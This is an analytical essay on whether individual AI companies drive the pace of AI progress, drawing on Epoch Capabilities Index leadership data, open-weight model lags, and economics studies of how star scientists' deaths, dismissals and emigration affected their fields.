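The same problem arises when we judge a field by its frontier, because the frontier is the field's best result. The best of ten results will usually be better than the best of five, even if the average result is the same. If teams' results follow a bell curve, we can calculate how far above the average the best one should be.

| Number of teams | Expected best result, in standard deviations above the average | In ECI points, if the standard deviation is 4 |
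|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10.0 |

A standard deviation of four points is realistic for AI. In Epoch AI's scores for June 2026, the best models from nine companies ranged from about 149 to 161, with a standard deviation of a little over 4.

Going from 10 teams to 20 raises the expected best score by 1.3 points, which is about five weeks of progress at 14 points a year. New companies can therefore raise the frontier without being better than the old ones, but this effect accounts for only a small part of AI's recent pace. The result depends on the distribution. If the quality of results followed Lotka's law, doubling the number of tries would roughly double the best result, and headcount would matter far more.

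The calculation also predicts that if nine equally good companies differed only by chance, the first would be about 2 ECI points ahead of the second. Being in first place is therefore very weak evidence that a company sets the pace.

### How often the lead has changed

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then to June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, for 98 days.

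The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times, but Epoch counts models rather than companies, and one OpenAI model often replaced another. OpenAI led Epoch's scores almost continuously from September 2024 to June 2026. Google took the lead twice, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, for about three weeks each time. Globaia, a website that uses Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between companies from GPT-4 to November 2026.

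Many of these changes are also too small to mean much. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released models that Epoch AI scored 0.3 points apart. In June, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, but a later version of Epoch's table put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3. Epoch recalculates every score when it adds new results, so past rankings can change.

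Anthropic took a clearer lead on 9 November 2026 when it released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 against 169 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They put the chance that Astra was more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at only 72%, which leaves a 28% chance that Anthropic already had the better model before Fable 5.2 appeared.

Who leads also depends on the test. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra led overall and in mathematics at its release, while Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by three points. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis.

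OpenAI led for so long that chance is an unlikely explanation, since equally good companies would have shared the lead more evenly. It may have had better researchers or more computing power, or it may just have released models more often. We can judge how much the frontier depended on OpenAI by how long a rival took to reach each score.

| OpenAI model | Released | First rival to reach its score | Days later |
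|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 352 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (0.3 points short) | 47 |

If OpenAI had disappeared and its rivals had carried on as they did, the frontier since late 2024 would have been roughly two to three months behind where it was, but rising at about the same rate. The delay could have been shorter, because companies don't always release their best models. For example, Epoch's June table has no score for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The delay could also have been much longer, because the rivals might have progressed more slowly without OpenAI's ideas to copy.

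The public frontier did not move during the 352 days when GPT-4 was furthest ahead of its competitors, so a dominant company does not necessarily set the pace of progress.

### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how quickly others can match a leading company's score. According to Epoch AI, the best of them lagged the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points (90% interval: 7 to 11), from January to May 2026. The average lag from January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

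Epoch's estimate that open models lag closed ones by four months depends on a lenient rule. Epoch resampled its benchmark scores many times and counted an open model as caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the estimated lag rose to six months. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap is about seven months of progress, so six or seven months is probably the better estimate for a forecaster.

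Newer estimates cover only particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag of open-weight models at six to seven months on cybersecurity (October 2026) and about seven months on reasoning about furniture assembly (September 2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, matched four-month-old closed models on short cybersecurity tasks and seven-month-old ones on longer tasks. In earlier tests, the institute had found a lag of six to ten months.

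The true gap may be larger than the ECI suggests. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more to public ones, and that closed companies sometimes don't release their best models.

According to Epoch AI, every model that has led the ECI since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven.

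### A shared pace or one leader's

AI companies that improve at similar speeds could be responding to the same inputs. They mostly train similar networks on chips from a few suppliers, and Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If this growth drives progress, removing the leader would delay progress by a few months and leave its rate almost unchanged.

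But chip supply can't explain why progress sped up in 2024, because capacity additions had grown even faster in 2023, at about sixfold a year. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced first, are a likelier cause of the field-wide speedup. Epoch AI calculates that models without reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year, less than half the pace of the frontier.

Whether OpenAI caused the change depends on how soon someone else would have found the method. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that several companies produced reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less computing power. It compares this to the four-minute mile, because other companies may invest in an idea once they know it works. OpenAI deserves much more credit if rivals started only because they had seen o1 than if they were already close, in which case it brought the faster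 pace forward by a few months. The release dates are consistent with both explanations.

Smaller companies lag the leaders by less than their spending would predict, which is some evidence of copying. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. On the middle estimates for the field's inputs, effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, so a company with a tenth of the computing power and equally good algorithms should be about a year behind. A lag of four to seven months implies that the smaller companies make up a factor of roughly 2.6 to 4.6 in some other way. This calculation is rough because the tenfold gap is in total spending, and the gap in training computation may be smaller.

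Some of that factor probably comes from training on the outputs of rivals' models, which is usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that distillation might reduce the computing power needed several-fold, though probably less than tenfold. Epoch thinks the smaller companies are unlikely to innovate faster than the large ones, because most research spending goes on experiments and the large companies can run more of them.

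Large companies also learn from smaller ones' published work, and researchers move in both directions. But distillation needs a better model to learn from, so it can bring a company close to the frontier but not past it. If the leading companies all stopped, the followers would probably keep their pace for some months and then slow down. We can't tell from the public record what would happen if only one leader stopped, but the short catch-up times among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic suggest the effect would be small.

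Both explanations could be partly right. Shared inputs may support the pace between jumps, while a leader sometimes determines when the next jump comes. If the followers fall behind at each jump and then catch up, averaging over several years would make their lag look constant.

This balance could change if AI does more of the research, because the companies with the best models could use them to pull away from the rest. METR's estimate that progress has sped up 1.9-fold at Anthropic, compared with 1.4-fold across all developers, may be an early sign of that. Fable 5.2 scored higher than the trend for earlier reasoning models predicted, but Bogaart and colleagues note that this is only one data point. A rival that took as long to catch up as Google took to match GPT-5 would still reach a score of 174 by late February 2027. If rivals took much longer, that would be the best evidence since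 GPT-4 that one company had pulled away from the others.

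## What happened when leading scientists died, left or arrived

No leading AI company has left the field, but other sciences have suddenly lost leading researchers to death, political purges and emigration. Economists treat these events as natural experiments, in which an outside event changes one factor for some researchers and not for others.

The method compares changes in two groups:

effect = (affected group after / before) ÷ (comparison group after / before) − 1

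Suppose the coauthors of a scientist who died go from 4 papers a year to 3.8, while similar researchers whose coauthor is still alive go from 4 to 4.2. The ratios are 0.95 and 1.05, so the death reduced the coauthors' output by about 10%. Without the comparison group, the estimated loss would be 5%.

This comparison works only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the event. Nobody can test that directly, but economists can check whether the groups followed similar trends beforehand and choose events unrelated to the research. A heart attack is a better event to study than a resignation, since people often resign because their work has stalled.

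A star scientist's departure can affect the star's collaborators, institution and field differently. If the star's old team loses a grant to a rival team, for example, the collaborators are worse off, though the field may be no slower. The claim that stars set the pace is about the field, but most studies measure the effect on collaborators or institutions, because it is much easier to list coauthors than to define a field's boundary.

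### Collaborators

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at an average age of 57. They followed 5,267 of the stars' coauthors at medical schools and matched nearly all of them with researchers of similar age and output whose eminent coauthor had not died. They counted each researcher's papers per year, giving more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

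After a star's death, coauthors' output fell by about 8% compared with the matched group. Part of this was the loss of joint papers, but the number of papers coauthors wrote without the star also fell, by about 5%. The decline took three or four years to become clear, and output did not recover. A star had 47 coauthors on average, so a 5% loss from each adds up to the output of roughly two and a half average coauthors, in addition to the star's own lost papers.

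Azoulay and colleagues think the coauthors had lost a source of ideas. Those whose topics overlapped most with the star's had an extra loss of 11–12%. Coauthors did not lose noticeably more if the star had sat on a government funding panel, which suggests that lost favours were not the main cause. The star's citations also seemed to matter more than the star's grants, though the difference was only marginally significant. These comparisons don't rule out other favours, such as influence with journal editors.

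The estimated loss depends on which deaths Azoulay and colleagues included. In a 2007 draft, they reported that output fell 8–18% among the coauthors of 137 stars who died. By December 2008 they had 161 stars and a fall of 5–10%, and the 112 sudden deaths gave a fall of 5–8%. The loss was permanent in all three versions.

The Nazi purge of German universities provides a similar test. Most professors were civil servants, and in April 1933 the new government ordered the dismissal of civil servants who were Jewish or "politically unreliable". *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger 2009) traces the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938. Between 13% and 18% of them, depending on the subject, lost their posts in 1933 and 1934. Most emigrated, and it became almost impossible for them to collaborate with scientists still in Germany.

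In Germany, losing a coauthor of average quality to dismissal cut a researcher's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Mathematicians wrote too few joint papers to test the effect. Output fell only for researchers who had published with the dismissed scientist in the previous four years, whereas in the American data recent coauthors lost only slightly more than old ones. The German figures deserve less weight because the summary of the published version, *Peer effects in science* (2011), leaves them out.

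Coauthors may even gain from a departure if they can stay in touch. In *The Global Race for Talent* (2025), Marta Prato studied inventors who moved between Europe and the United States. Migrants' patenting rose by about a third after they moved, and their former co-inventors at home patented about 16% more. This evidence is weaker than evidence from sudden deaths or purges, because inventors choose when to move and may do so just as their work is taking off, which would help their co-inventors anyway. Still, it suggests that losing contact with a star harms collaborators much more than the move itself does.

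### Departments and students

The Nazi dismissals affected departments unevenly. Göttingen, one of the world's leading universities at the time, lost 40% of its physicists and almost 60% of its mathematicians but none of its chemists. Waldinger could therefore compare scientists in departments that lost many members with scientists in departments that lost none.

To his surprise, the remaining scientists published about as much as they would have otherwise. This was true even when he counted only people in the same specialism, such as theoretical physics, as colleagues, and when the dismissed scientists were exceptionally good. One likely reason is that colleagues seldom worked together. Only 3–5% of papers in the three subjects had a coauthor on the faculty of the same university, and scientists could discuss their research by letter with people elsewhere.

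The American study of sudden deaths supports the same conclusion. Coauthors at the star's own institution lost no more output than coauthors elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that this result is harder to interpret, because a university may compensate the people a star leaves behind.

Doctoral students depended on their department much more than professors did. According to Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science citation database, Waldinger found that students' chances of publishing their dissertations in top journals and their job prospects suffered after the dismissals. His paper on mathematics students, *Quality Matters* (2010), reports that a department whose professors were one standard deviation better raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10. The summary of another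 version of *Peer Effects in Science* attributes the difference between students and professors to the networks that professors already had outside their university and students did not.

If this holds generally, a field that loses its leading scientists could keep its pace for years while the established researchers carry on, then slow down when the poorly trained students take over. A forecaster who checked the field's output two years after the loss would see no sign of the damage.

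The department lost output even if the colleagues who remained published as much as before. Suppose 3 of a department's 20 scientists wrote a third of its papers. When they leave, its output falls by a third. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger compared the dismissals with wartime bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with about 0.05 for losing 10% of its buildings. The bombed departments recovered, while those that had lost scientists were still behind decades later.

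*Why Stars Matter* (2014), by Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl, examined what happened when departments of evolutionary biology hired a star. The existing staff did not become more productive overall. Those who worked on topics related to the star's published more after the star arrived, while the rest published less. The main benefit was that the department attracted better recruits afterwards, especially if it was middle-ranking.

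Departments choose when to hire, so this study is more open to doubt than the ones about deaths. A university that has just received a large donation might hire a star and several other good scientists, and the effect of the money could then be mistaken for the effect of the star. The finding is also of little help in judging the pace of a field, because the better recruits would presumably have worked somewhere else, and the department may have gained them at the expense of others.

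### What happens to the field

Economists who want to know what happens to a whole field have to include people who never worked with the star. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) did this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, which studies 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, about half of them after a long illness. The title comes from the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die.

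Azoulay and colleagues started from a paper that the star's laboratory had published in the last five years of the star's life, and defined a subfield as the papers that PubMed lists as similar to it. PubMed, the American government's index of medical research, identifies similar papers from their titles, abstracts and subject headings. A definition based on citations or coauthorship would have favoured the star's friends. The method gave 3,076 subfields with an average of 76 papers at the time of the death. They matched these with about 31,000 subfields of living stars, using papers from the same journal and year with similar numbers of authors and citations.

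After a star died, the star's collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield and everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the increase among the others outweighed their loss:

| Authors | Share of papers before | Change after the death | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborators of the star | 11% | −20.7% | −2.3 points |
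| Everyone else | 89% | +8.6% | +7.6 points |
| Total | 100% | | +5.3% |

The total in the table is approximated from the separate figures. The direct estimate is +5.2%, with a 95% interval from about −1% to +11%. The coauthor study found losses, but it included only the people most likely to suffer, so its findings are compatible with a subfield that does as well as before.

The papers from non-collaborators were often important ones, as far as citations can show. Azoulay and colleagues ranked them by long-run citations against all papers of the same year:

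| Citation rank of the paper | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

Only the last three changes are statistically distinguishable from zero. Some of the increase in the most cited papers may occur because scientists who would have cited the star's next paper have to cite someone else's. But a rise of more than a third in these papers is hard to reconcile with the idea that the star had been driving the subfield's progress.

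Most of these papers came from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield while the star was alive, though few were beginners. They worked on the subfield's main questions but drew on newer research from elsewhere. The number of papers that cited nothing from within the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number that did cite it hardly changed.

### Why outsiders waited

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars kept outsiders away by controlling money and journals. In the five years before their deaths, only 3 of the 452 stars had sat on a panel that judged applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and only 3 had edited a journal. Outsiders seem instead to have been reluctant to compete with such prominent scientists. After a star died, the number of papers by outsiders rose by 13% in the subfields of stars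 with above-average citations and by 4% in the others.

Former collaborators could still discourage newcomers after a star died. Among the most eminent stars, the increase in papers by outsiders disappeared when the star's collaborators had sat on funding panels. That group included only about 1,550 subfields, and the deaths did not randomly determine whose collaborators sat on panels, so this is only a correlation.

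The results fit Planck's remark less neatly than the title suggests. Stars who died relatively young account for most of the effect, and the deaths of older ones changed little. The newcomers rarely overturned what the subfield believed. Using a version of the disruption index, Azoulay and colleagues found that the new papers added to earlier work without displacing it. So a star's death seems to help a field more by letting in new methods than by freeing it from mistakes that leading figures had defended.

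The totals have more serious limits for forecasting a field's rate of progress. Azoulay and colleagues excluded the star's own papers from every count. If the star had written more than about 5% of a subfield's papers (about four in a subfield of 80), losing them would cancel the whole 5.2% gain. The gain is also relative to subfields that did not lose a star. Papers per year fell in both groups from about two years before the death, but more slowly in the subfields that lost a star.

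The outsiders did not publish more in total after the star's death, so the papers they wrote in the star's subfield replaced papers they would have written in others. A subfield that loses a star can therefore keep its pace by drawing researchers from other subfields, without changing the number of papers published across medicine. Nobody knows whether the papers the outsiders gave up would have been as valuable, so Azoulay and colleagues decline to say whether science as a whole gained.

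Their data come only from the life sciences, which have small laboratories and many subfields. Newcomers could find it much harder to take over in fields like particle physics, where a few people control expensive equipment. Large clinical trials are the nearest equivalent in medicine, and the estimates for subfields that depend on them were similar, though imprecise.

### Chemists and mathematicians who emigrated

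Arrivals can show whether a field speeds up when it gains people. Many of the scientists whom Germany expelled went to the United States. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger compared patents by American inventors in the areas of chemistry where the émigrés had worked with those in the areas of German chemists who did not emigrate to America. After 1933, patents rose by 31% more in the émigrés' areas.

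Émigrés might have chosen areas that were about to boom in America, so Moser and colleagues also predicted the émigrés' areas from those in which all dismissed chemists, including those who went elsewhere, had worked before 1933. They again found a substantial increase. The growth came mainly from inventors who were new to these areas, as those already there did not become much more productive. As with the deaths, the pace changed because people moved into an area, and some of the new inventors may have left other parts of chemistry.

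The outcome was different in mathematics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than a thousand mathematicians emigrated, about a tenth of the Soviet total, and many settled in the United States. Soviet and American mathematicians had worked in isolation from each other for decades and had specialised in different branches, so the newcomers affected some Americans far more than others. George Borjas and Kirk Doran tracked American mathematicians in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012).

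American mathematicians whose branches overlapped with Soviet strengths published less after the émigrés arrived. They were more likely to move to lower-ranked universities or stop publishing, and less likely to write an outstanding paper. The émigrés' papers made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total grew much. Because the number of jobs was fixed, the three hundred good mathematicians who arrived mostly displaced others.

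If journals publish a fixed number of pages, the number of papers in them can't rise however much mathematics improves. Better papers may have replaced worse ones, and a count of papers would miss this. Citations help a little, but they also go to a limited number of papers.

In *Which Peers Matter?* (2015), Borjas and Doran also studied the mathematicians who stayed behind. Those who lost a first-rate coauthor did worse, while those who lost competitors in their own branch tended to do better. The life sciences show the same split. Because mathematics has much smaller teams and the departures had a different cause, this is the nearest thing to an independent confirmation of the result for subfields.

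The different results for chemists and mathematicians can be explained by whether the field had room to grow. American chemical companies could hire more researchers in a promising area, whereas mathematics departments had few posts and rarely created new ones. Room to grow also explains why stars can either attract people or keep them away. Émigré chemists created opportunities for others by bringing knowledge that few Americans had, while a star in an established subfield had already taken the best opportunities there.

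AI has had more room for newcomers than either, since companies have been increasing their research budgets several-fold a year. But AI researchers compete for computing power as well as jobs. A star who joins a company with a fixed supply of chips may take computing power from colleagues' experiments, much as the Soviet mathematicians took jobs.

### Losing many stars, or only their work

Individual deaths are weak evidence of what would happen if a field lost many of its leaders at once. The 452 deaths occurred over 29 years among about 13,000 star scientists, or around one in 800 each year. For every subfield that lost its leader, hundreds of others could supply newcomers. If the whole top 5% disappeared, the outsiders who filled those gaps would be missing too.

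The German dismissals come closer to that case, because they removed about a seventh of the country's scientists in the affected subjects, and in physics and mathematics the dismissed scientists were better than average. Germany was also the leading scientific country at the time, winning 42% of the Nobel Prizes in chemistry between 1910 and 1940. But Waldinger cites quantitative work concluding that the dismissals contributed only mildly to America overtaking Germany. Most of the dismissed scientists resumed work abroad, so the purge is better evidence about how losing top scientists affects a country than about how it affects a field.

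During and after the First World War, scientists lost access to the work of colleagues who were still alive. The war split scientists into Allied and Central camps, and the Allies then barred those from Germany and its former partners from international conferences and associations until the mid-1920s. Journals arrived late or not at all. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger studied the effects in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018).

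One study of the First World War compared scientists in fields where most of the best recent research had come from the opposing camp with scientists in fields where it had come from their own. Both groups lived through the war, so the comparison should largely cancel out its general disruption. After 1914, the scientists who had depended on foreign work published fewer papers in top journals, produced less research that earned Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms, including terms that later appeared in patents.

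Iaria and colleagues found that losing access to the most cited papers did the most harm. Output fell twice as much for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3%. The most able scientists suffered the largest absolute losses. The main weakness is that the war may have harmed some fields more than others for different reasons. For example, scientists in a field that relied on German chemistry in 1913 might also have been drawn into work on explosives.

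Scientists who could not read the best German papers did worse because no substitute reached them in time. This is the best evidence for the view that a few people matter for everyone else, but it is about papers, and the claim about star scientists is about the people who write them. If those German scientists had never existed, others might have written similar papers, and the deaths in the life sciences suggest that this often happens.

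The distinction applies to AI companies that keep their methods secret. Their researchers stay in the field, but everyone else loses access to their best work, which is closer to the boycott than to a star's death. Rivals could slow down as a result, and how much would depend on whether they could find the methods themselves or learn them from people who leave those companies.
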